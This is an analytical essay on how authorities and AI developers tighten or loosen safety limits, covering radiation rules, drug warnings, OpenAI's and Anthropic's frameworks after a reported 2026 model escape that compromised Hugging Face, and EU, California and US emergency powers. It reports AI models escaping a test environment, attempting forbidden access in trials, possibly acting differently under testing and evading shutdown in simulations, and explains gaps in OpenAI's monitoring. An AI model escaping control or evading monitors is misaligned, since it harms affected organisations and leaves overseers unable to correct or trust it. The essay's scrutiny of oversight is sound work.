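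The NRC had rejected similar ideas in 2021. It had received three petitions in 2015 to abandon the linear model, drop ALARA and double the yearly limit for workers to 100 mSv, partly on the theory that low doses are good for people. The agency found no compelling evidence for the theory and no support from the main scientific advisory bodies.

The Energy Department, which regulates its own laboratories and contractors, moved first. A draft memo quoted in Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Department of Energy Seeks to Eliminate Radiation Protections* (2025) proposed removing ALARA from all the department's directives and, once a rulemaking was complete, from its worker safety regulation. According to Law360's *Radiation Standard Shift Might Add Complications For Cos*, the memo relied on an Idaho National Laboratory report that found no consistent, statistically significant harm in studies of people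 exposed to 100 mSv a year or less.

The energy secretary, Chris Wright, initialled the memo on 9 January 2026 (Camacho, *DOE eliminates Eisenhower-era radiation standard to boost nuclear projects*, 2026). A week later, a spokesperson said the department had not yet removed or changed the standards (Exchange Monitor, *DOE denies ditching ALARA*, 2026). By July, it had stopped using ALARA (McDermott, *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, Associated Press, 2026). The department acted without a public rulemaking, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

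The NRC published its proposal in July 2026. It kept the linear model because it found no alternative that scientists agree on. It also rejected determinate limits for cancer, citing a 2020 review which concluded that if a harmless dose exists, it is no higher than 10 mSv. A limit below that would be less than a fifth of today's 50 mSv, so following the order's suggestion could have tightened the rules.

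The agency did propose to drop ALARA and instead require employers to take set precautions as doses pass set levels. The NRC argues that "reasonably achievable" gives companies no clear point at which to stop. AIP mentions an NRC benchmark of $5,200 for each person-rem avoided. A person-rem is one rem (10 mSv) received by one person. At a 5% risk of fatal cancer per sievert, the benchmark works out to about $10 million per death prevented. The NRC says companies generally spend well above this. A plant that spends $50,000 per person-rem is paying $100 million to prevent one death, and the money could almost certainly save more lives elsewhere.

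The NRC's proposal would keep the dose limit figures but let a worker exceed some yearly limits if the total over several years stayed low enough, and let companies apply for higher limits for the public. The agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, stresses that the limits are not changing. The Union of Concerned Scientists objects in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) that the agency is weakening protection while confirming the science behind it. Katy Huff, a nuclear engineer, had already complained of rushed consultation and a lack of new evidence in the American Nuclear Society's *Katy Huff on the impact of loosening radiation regulations* (2026). When Senator Patty Murray asked for more than 45 days of public comment, Nieh (2026) refused.

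Even without new evidence about cancer, a government may decide that it has been paying too much to reduce a small risk, but it then needs good evidence about costs. The NRC estimates that its proposal would save industry and regulators about $10.5 million a year. If the total dose rose by about 2,000 person-rem a year, the added harm, valued at $5,200 per person-rem, would cancel that saving. The increase would cause roughly one additional fatal cancer a year. Supporters expect a much larger benefit from faster reactor development, but the agency has not quantified that benefit. Fortune (2026) reports that the industry says it will keep doses low anyway, partly because work in areas of high radiation is slow and expensive. If so, both the savings and the added risk will be small.

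The NRC demanded stronger evidence for tightening limits. US advisers had recommended cutting the limit for the lens of the eye from 150 to 50 mSv a year because of new findings on cataracts. The agency called the findings preliminary and kept the old limit, noting that it is less than half the estimated threshold for cataracts, although doses add up from year to year.

The NRC planned to issue its final rules in November 2026, according to AIP. On 22 October it completed a different rule, on using test data from government reactor projects. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes that rule as the first major change to reactor regulations under the order. The radiation rule was still a proposal at that point.

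### The evidence needed to relax a limit

Restricting saccharin and varenicline took much less evidence than relaxing the restrictions. Tumours in rats were enough for a ban on saccharin, but lifting its warning label took an explanation of the tumours, decades of human data and an act of Congress. The FDA based varenicline's boxed warning on case reports and removed it after a trial of more than 8,000 people. The warnings on hormones followed the opposite pattern, as the FDA imposed them after a large trial and removed them after a review that involved no comparable new trial.

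In principle the same test applies in both directions. In the earlier example, an interim rule was worth having as long as the probability of a real hazard was above 6%, and the first evidence put it at 10%. Suppose that a trial then finds no harm. If the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a real hazard and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the probability falls to

(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.023, or 2.3%,

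and the regulator should lift the rule. Keeping it would lose about £7 million a month. If a smaller trial had only a 30% chance of detecting the hazard, the same result would leave the probability at 7.6%, and the rule should stay. Lifting a restriction can therefore require a large study even when a weak signal was enough to justify it.

A regulator that requires such a study when it imposes the restriction can specify the study's size and decide who pays. This worked for varenicline because Pfizer had a legal duty to run the trial and a commercial reason to want the answer. Keown (2016), in *FDA Drops Black Box Warning on Pfizer’s Anti-Smoking Drug Chantix*, reports that the company had fought the boxed warning almost since the drug's approval. Dozens of companies sell menopausal hormones, so none had as strong a reason to pay for a large trial in younger women.

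Radiation is a harder case because the effect of a low dose is too small for an ordinary study to detect. Suppose 10,000 workers each receive 10 mSv. The ICRP's 1990 estimate for workers implies that 4 of them will die of cancer as a result. About 2,000 will die of solid cancers anyway, and chance alone often moves that number up or down by 40. Even INWORKS, the large study of nuclear workers, could not estimate the risk precisely at low doses.

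The NRC could still find out whether dropping ALARA increases workers' doses, since employers already measure them. It would need to compare records from before and after the change and set a date for deciding whether to restore the old rule. But the proposal would introduce a threshold for reporting doses to the agency, which could make a gradual rise harder to spot.

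## AI developers revising their own limits in 2026

The companies that build the most capable AI systems mostly set their own safety limits, whereas regulators such as the FAA and the NRC set limits for others. Each company publishes a safety framework that lists capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, and the safeguards required when a model reaches them. The same company tests the model, decides whether it has crossed a threshold and amends the framework.

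### What OpenAI counts as "Critical"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers a model's ability to make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and speed up AI research. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs strong safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, because it could do severe harm before anyone outside the company uses it. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

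In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can do either of these things:

- find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-defended critical systems, without human help
- devise new kinds of cyberattack and carry them out from start to finish against well-defended targets, given only a general goal

OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at the Critical threshold until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It had not yet written that standard in April 2025, but it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the threshold.

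### From the Hugging Face breach to Astra's release

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or reach the internet, then reviewed each job before letting it resume.

A second trigger was Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in the breach. After a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also voluntarily told the White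 House.

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any of its development over safety concerns.

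OpenAI had also expanded its monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. The company said it would "evolve" its framework to bring the new safeguards together. Constantin (2026) described this as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that its Astra model was Critical. Astra had scored 100% on a test of exploiting known flaws, but those flaws might have been in its training data. So OpenAI built a second test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra did far better than the previous model and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of an operating system.

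OpenAI planned to release Astra soon, but at first only a small group of testers would have access to its most advanced cyber abilities. It had restarted the large training run on 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experiments.

By November OpenAI had tightened its practices further. On 16 November it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations were starting to assess its safeguards from inside the company. Two days later it published *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to 日本時事新聞's summary, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

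OpenAI had apparently still not published the revised framework by early December, more than three months after promising it. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), from May, explains how the company meets legal requirements but leaves the *Preparedness Framework* as the basis for managing the most serious risks. The April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, which does not yet specify the Critical standard, therefore seems to remain in force.

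### "Cannot rule out" as a trigger

If OpenAI had waited for confirmation, it would have worked on Astra under the old controls for another 25 days. The framework supports acting sooner because it treats any single test as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since better testing methods may later reveal more, and requires extra safeguards even for models that OpenAI only forecasts will become Critical.

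The phrase "cannot rule out" does not specify how likely the danger must be. In the earlier example of an interim rule, tightening was worthwhile once the probability of a real hazard passed 6%. A company that takes the phrase to mean more than 1% would sometimes tighten its limits when it was not worthwhile, while one that takes it to mean more than 30% would ignore a hazard with a probability of 20%. OpenAI's announcement gave no probability, so outsiders cannot tell how cautious it was.

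A developer may also reach the point where it can never rule out a danger, because improving models get full marks on the available tests and a perfect score gives little indication of how much more a model could do. In February, OpenAI's rival Anthropic described a similar difficulty with its model Claude Opus 4.6. It decided that the model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

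Stopping training is too disruptive to do every time, unlike writing a report. A pause that starts because tests cannot rule out a danger may never end if ending it requires a reassuring test result. OpenAI ended its pauses when it judged its safeguards strong enough, which is a more practical condition, provided somebody can check that judgement.

### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

OpenAI's new monitoring system starts with detectors that examine a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

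The FAA's 2018 directive on the 737 MAX let the aircraft keep flying until somebody decided to ground them. Under OpenAI's rule, uncertainty leads to a stop. This makes sense when a pause costs much less than a breach. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pause wastes $50,000 of computing time and that letting a real breach continue does $10 million of damage. Pausing is then worthwhile if the chance that the alert is real exceeds

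50,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.005, or 1 in 200.

Staff should let the activity continue only if they are at least 99.5% sure that the alert is false, so "conclusively" is about the right standard.

Under the rule, a model could continue for an hour after OpenAI's monitors notice something, because OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes and the staff's 30 minutes come after that. The 35 seconds announced in November begin only when somebody gives the order. OpenAI has removed the wait for one kind of violation. Work now stops automatically if monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞.

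People may also apply the rule less strictly over time. If almost every alert turns out to be false, tired staff could start dismissing them without a proper check. The research team, which helps to decide, may also want to avoid pauses because they interrupt its work. OpenAI could guard against this by publishing how many alerts staff cleared and how many of those they later found to be real.

### Whether the pause was late and partial

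OpenAI did not notice the Hugging Face breach when it happened, according to a report by The Verge cited in eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges that its monitoring focused on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. It was also late in revising the framework, which it had expected to do before it had a Critical model.

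AI Lab Watch had pointed out this gap earlier in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a response to the 2025 version. It called the new framework an improvement but "underspecified", and not much of a commitment because it generally did not say how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

The pause was partial. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were restricting or slowing some models, but neither was stopping. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and the Astra work that met its new controls.

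A complete halt would also have stopped the safety studies, which is a good reason to let some work continue. OpenAI used the smaller runs to test its safeguards and moved safety research into the more secure environments first. A later test imitated the conditions of the Hugging Face breach. The older model GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of the trials, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, although OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that a model may behave differently when it is being tested.

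The decision to restart is harder to defend. OpenAI resumed its largest run four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. The company said new safety and security requirements were in place, but without a published Critical standard, outsiders cannot check whether those requirements were strict enough to justify lifting the halt.

### Anthropic drops an unconditional promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk below acceptable levels. Anthropic gave up that commitment in February 2026. The latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers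 stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of AI development and the world could become less safe.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research group GovAI, argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it will not follow in practice. But it warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

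Anthropic revised the policy four more times in the next five months.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite, which also introduced regular public reports on risk |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated AI research; confirms that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
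| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New threshold for AI that helps to create novel biological or chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Narrower threshold for automated AI research; fewer employees guaranteed a fully unredacted risk report |

Anthropic's board approves each change after consulting the trust, and the company does not have to publish the new text until the day it takes effect. Every revision therefore follows what a government agency would consider a fast-track procedure. This allowed Anthropic to clarify two passages within six weeks after readers pointed out that they were unclear. It also lets the company loosen a limit as quickly as it can tighten one, without hearing objections first.

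### If rivals have weaker safeguards

OpenAI's framework lets it lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

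Anthropic now writes conditions about competitors into its strictest promises, which apply to models that cross its threshold for automated research. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the relevant competitors can already make such an argument, it will delay until it can too. Neither promise applies if a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind or ahead. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on comparisons with rivals, the board and the trust must still approve the risk report.

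The case for such clauses is strongest when the danger comes from malicious users. Suppose a safeguard blocks 90% of attempts to misuse a model, but 95% of the people it blocks can do the same harm with a rival's unprotected model. The safeguard then prevents only

0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, or 4.5%

of the harm, while legitimate users bear its full cost.

This argument does not work for a model that causes harm by itself. If an OpenAI model breaks into another company's systems, a competitor's carelessness does not reduce the damage. OpenAI's clause covers both dangers, but its condition about overall risk should prevent the company from relaxing its protection against its own models.

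Even for misuse, the clause could start a slow decline in safeguards. A company that blocks 99% of attempts could drop to 91% if a rival blocked only 90%, and still be the more protective of the two. It would also have to judge the rival's safeguards mostly from the outside.

### A threshold that was hard to define

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is meant to identify when AI begins to dramatically speed up its own development. One way to meet it is for AI to double the overall rate of progress. If a combined measure of computing power and efficiency normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate means fitting two years of growth into one, for 81-fold growth (9 × 9).

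Version 3.4 clarified a case that this definition had left unclear, in which other sources of progress run out and AI makes up the difference, so the overall rate stays the same. Progress would be much slower without AI, but Anthropic decided that this case does not cross the threshold, because the trend may continue without accelerating. The reasoning is plausible, but the decision makes the threshold harder to reach.

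Anthropic made this change on 8 July. Its *Risk Report* (2026) appeared in August, and METR, which evaluates AI models, had access to a private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July, a week after the change, was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

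Five days after METR's review, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic bases the decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. According to a document published a day earlier with its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that model probably did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts both expected and observed acceleration. A forecast can therefore trigger stronger measures before the hazard arrives, unlike a count of accidents or injuries.

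### The delay announced on 30 November

When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic said that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model by at least six weeks.

Anthropic has moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next frontier Claude model from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wants the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to safety projects and other work. It will wait 14 days before using any new model to help improve future ones, according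 to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026).

Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, whereas OpenAI acted after a breach and an alarming test result. Acting before an incident is safer, but it makes the right length of a delay harder to judge because there is no specific fault to fix. Anthropic had previously planned to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

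Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the announcement came amid growing criticism of Anthropic from AI safety advocates, and that the company's shares rose on the news. Investors evidently did not see the six-week delay as a serious loss, though a longer one might worry them more if competitors kept training.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the delay, still describes stopping AI development as infeasible and undesirable. It calls for legislation that would require every frontier developer to assess its risks, admit outside evaluators and observe speed limits on AI that improves itself.

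## Emergency powers in AI law, in force and proposed

The European Union and California have laws that cover the most capable AI models. EU regulators can take a dangerous AI system off the market, while California can demand incident reports but cannot stop a model. The US Congress is considering bills that would let the federal government block a model.

### Taking an AI system off the European market

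The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems much like other products. Under Article 79, a national regulator with good reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must check whether the system complies with the Act. If it does not, the regulator tells the company to correct or withdraw it. If the company fails to act in time, the regulator must impose provisional measures, such as a national ban, and notify the European Commission and the other member states. The later steps are faster for uses of AI that the Act prohibits.

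| Step | Most breaches | Prohibited uses |
|---|---|---|
| Company corrects or withdraws the system | At most 15 working days | At most 15 working days |
| Commission or another member state may object | 3 months from notification | 30 days from notification |
| If anyone objects, the Commission decides | 6 months from notification | 60 days from notification |

The national ban stays in force during this review. If nobody objects, or if the Commission approves the ban under Article 81, the other member states must restrict the system too. If the Commission finds the ban unjustified, the country must lift it. A regulator can therefore protect people in its own country within weeks of finding a breach, but people elsewhere in the EU may wait six months unless their own regulators act.

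Under Article 79, a regulator must find a breach before imposing a ban, and the ban is provisional only because the Commission may overturn it. In food trade, by contrast, a measure is provisional because the evidence is insufficient.

A newly discovered hazard may involve no breach, as with the toy that met its standard but was too loud. Article 82 covers this case for high-risk systems, which include AI used in recruitment, lending and policing. If such a system complies with the Act but still presents a risk, the regulator can require the company to remove the risk by a set date. The Commission then reviews the measure, but the Act sets no deadline for the review. The power will probably have little practical use until the rules on high-risk systems apply, in December 2027 at the earliest.

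The Commission itself supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and has had enforcement powers over them since 2 August 2026. A panel of independent scientists can alert it to a risk under Article 90, and Article 92 lets it evaluate a model. It can then ask the developer, under Article 93, to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw the model. This is formally a request, but a developer that ignores it can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

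Article 93 sets no minimum number of deaths. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that US bills define catastrophic risk by high thresholds of casualties or damage, while the EU also counts harms such as large-scale manipulation. But Article 93 applies to models on the market, so it gives the Commission no clear way to stop a company from training a model or using it internally. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, by contrast, already applies during development.

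### Changing the Act, and the ban on "nudification" apps

The Commission can amend parts of the AI Act through delegated acts, which take effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, a period either can extend by another three. Article 7 lets the Commission add high-risk uses, but only in areas the Act already lists. Article 51 lets it change the amount of computing power above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. The Act has no urgent version of this procedure.

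Prohibiting a new use of AI under the EU AI Act takes ordinary legislation. Article 112 requires the Commission to check every year whether the list of prohibitions needs changing, but the Parliament and member state governments must agree on any addition. The original Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law.

The ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into sexual images, went through much faster. Around the start of 2026, users had Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, alter photographs of real women and children to undress them, and posted the results on the social network X. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January, and the Commission opened an investigation under a separate law on online platforms. The AI Act offered little help because its rules on artificial images mainly required labels, so an app that labelled every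 picture as fake could have complied.

In November 2025, before the scandal, the Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act intended mainly to simplify the rules and postpone some of them. The Parliament and the governments added the ban while negotiating the package, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), the ban took effect on 2 December and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

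The ban therefore became law about seven months after the scandal and took effect four months later. That is quick for EU legislation, but it depended on luck. A suitable bill was already under negotiation, and the harm was so obvious that few people would defend it. If the scandal had come a year later, legislators would probably have needed a new bill.

The same amendment also loosened the Act by delaying the duties on high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties for uses such as recruitment moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI built into regulated products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Commission had argued that companies could not comply properly because the technical standards were late. The amendment entered into force six days before the first old deadline, so companies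 that had prepared on time gained nothing by it.

### What developers must report in California

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

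The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain kinds of behaviour:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
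- escape from the control of its developer or user

Large developers must publish a framework for managing these risks. Anthropic endorsed the bill partly because it makes developers publicly accountable for their frameworks, with financial penalties if they break their commitments. A company can still loosen its framework, but it must publish any significant change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

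In California, loss of control of a model and theft of its weights are reportable only if they cause death or bodily injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls, that is reportable without an injury, but only if the model's behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Nobody reported a physical injury from the Hugging Face breach, so a similar escape would not be reportable as loss of control, though it might be as deception.

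By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. This review is useful because the law defines frontier models by the computing power used to train them, currently more than 10²⁶ operations. As training becomes more efficient, models below that threshold could become just as dangerous as those above it. The required review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk, and only the legislature can change any of these definitions.

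### Anthropic's draft "blocking order"

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let the Commerce Department seek a "blocking order" to stop a model's release or use. Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) reports that officials would have to establish that the threat was imminent and that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. The possible harm would have to exceed California's thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion.

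Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the department would have to persuade a federal court to issue the order, and that the court would decide every question "without deference" to officials or independent evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm the order could do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

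The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz called the test an "absurdly high bar" and argued that the bill would leave people less safe than no bill at all. Some simple arithmetic supports the criticism of the imminence requirement. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 3% chance each month of enabling a cyberattack that does $5 billion of damage, and that blocking it would cost its developer and users $100 million a month. The expected damage is

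0.03 × $5 billion = $150 million a month,

so blocking the model is worthwhile. The chance of at least one attack within a year is about 31%. But a judge could reasonably decide that a 3% monthly risk is not imminent and refuse the order. The test has the same weakness as the "grave danger" test for emergency workplace standards, which suits sudden hazards better than slow ones.

The definition also leaves out harm that accumulates. If a model helped cause 1,000 separate attacks, each killing one person, no single incident would come near the threshold.

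Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the thresholds came directly from California law. The draft does repeat California's definition almost word for word. But California uses it mainly to decide which risks developers must assess and manage, while the draft uses it to decide when the government may intervene. A threshold that is reasonable for planning can be much too high for deciding when to stop a model, especially when combined with an imminence test.

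Cimino also said the government could still use other tools and companies would remain liable for harm. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the draft bars every other agency and official from suspending a model, so it would remove at least some of those tools. The draft would also override state laws on matters such as incident reporting and stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

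A draft AI safety bill would give independent evaluators 72 hours after completing an assessment to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The developer could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on their findings, so an evaluator that wanted repeat business would still have a reason not to report an imminent risk. Evaluators would not need a licence, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits.

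The draft would be hard to correct if any of this went wrong. Hashim reports that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what makes a model safe. Because the draft would override state laws, any stronger rule would need another act of Congress. The EU and California both gave officials at least a limited role in updating their laws.

Anthropic has reason to fear a broad emergency power. In mid-2026 the Trump administration used export controls to make it suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most powerful models, and the company took them offline for everyone. Independent court review would protect against an arbitrary order, but the public also needs protection while the court hears the case. A short emergency order would provide both protections if it lapsed without a judge's confirmation. Similarly, an EU country can suspend a medicine until the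 EU has reviewed the evidence.

An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as the policy framework the company had been promoting since June, but the draft does not match that framework well. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a power to block models that pose a "significant risk" of catastrophic harm, a lower bar than imminent risk. It opposed overriding state law unless the federal rules were at least as strict as the strongest measures it proposed, and it gave licensing evaluators as an example of a federal task. After the criticism, Cimino said the company would revise the wording on state laws because it was "not precise enough". He also accepted that it might be time to reconsider the thresholds.

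### A power to halt training

On 30 November, six weeks after the leak, Amodei proposed a broader power in the essay that announced Anthropic's own delay. He wrote that the government should be able to block commercial releases as well as "internal frontier training/deployments" that present "an unacceptable risk to the public". The passage, quoted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), does not require the risk to be imminent or set a minimum number of deaths. Decisions would follow a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret judgements.

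AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic delays its next AI model* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, describes this as a power to halt advanced AI development temporarily. That is compatible with Amodei's view that a general pause would be undesirable, because the government would stop particular models. If the test is unacceptable risk, a halt should end once the risk becomes acceptable, but a law would also need to specify who must prove that and how often officials must review the halt.

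A power over training matters because it may be too late to act once a model is finished. Nobody can recall a model after its weights have spread across the internet, and even a model that stays on its developer's computers might resist a shutdown. Amodei said in a September interview, covered in 龙's *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, that a powerful enough model could evade attempts to turn it off, and that this had already happened in simulations. He considered a legal "kill switch" one of several useful layers of protection.

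Officials can only halt dangerous training if they know about it. Amodei's essay therefore also proposes that companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or deploy it internally, and share sensitive findings with regulators or independent evaluators. The AI Act's market powers and California's injury-based reporting rules mostly apply later.

The essay also differs from the October draft in its treatment of state laws. Amodei now wants federal law to be "primarily" a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and also supports Amodei's demand that complying with AI law not shield companies from lawsuits over the harm they cause.

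### Bills before Congress

The main bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. It grew out of a June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. LawAI called that draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but warned that neither sponsor appeared to have the backing of their party's leaders.

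The FRONTIER Act requires independent evaluation and, unlike Anthropic's draft, sets standards for the evaluators. It also defines a critical safety incident more broadly than California's law does. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that three of the definition's four triggers require no harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, deception that subverts the developer's controls, and loss of control. The Hugging Face breach would probably have qualified. The commentary adds that the government could still act only on large events, so officials would see many warning signs they had no power to act on.

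Other proposals range from a narrow bill to a complete ban. In September, Semafor reported that senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing a bill, which Semafor considered the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Cruz said it concerns catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban artificial superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. Amodei opposes the ban because it would also mean giving up the medical benefits.

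Stanton reported on 30 November that federal AI legislation had largely stalled. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of the votes in each chamber.

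## Disasters and accumulated statistics as triggers

The EU banned "nudification" apps within a year of a public scandal, while the United States took more than 20 years from the first concerns about PFOA to set a legal limit on it. The table compares cases in which authorities tightened a limit, along with one revision that is still unfinished. The times run from the first credible sign of the hazard to the first binding change.

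| Case | Trigger | Time to binding change | Interim rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Crash, 2018 | 9 days | New crew procedure | Second crash, then a 20-month grounding |
| A320 family | Sudden descent, 2025 | 29 days | Computer fixed before the next flight | Order updated in 2026 |
| MD-11 | Crash, 2025 | 23 years (4 days from the crash) | No flight before an approved inspection | First aircraft back after six months |
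| DBCP | Sterile workers, 1977 | 16 years (about 2 months from the sperm tests) | Emergency standard | Permanent limit six months later |
| Elevidys | Two deaths, 2025 | 8 months | Company stopped the riskiest use | Approved use narrowed |
| Fukushima food in Korea | Nuclear accident, 2011 | Under a year | Extra tests, later wide bans | Mostly survived a WTO challenge |
| "Nudification" apps | Scandal, 2026 | 11 months | None in the AI Act | EU ban |
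| Saccharin | Tumours in rats, 1977 | Under a year | Warning label | Label repealed in 2000 |
| Menopausal hormones | Large trial, 2002 | About a year | None | FDA began removing most warnings in 2025 |
| Vioxx | Large trial, 2000 | 22 months | None | Weak label change, then withdrawal in 2004 |
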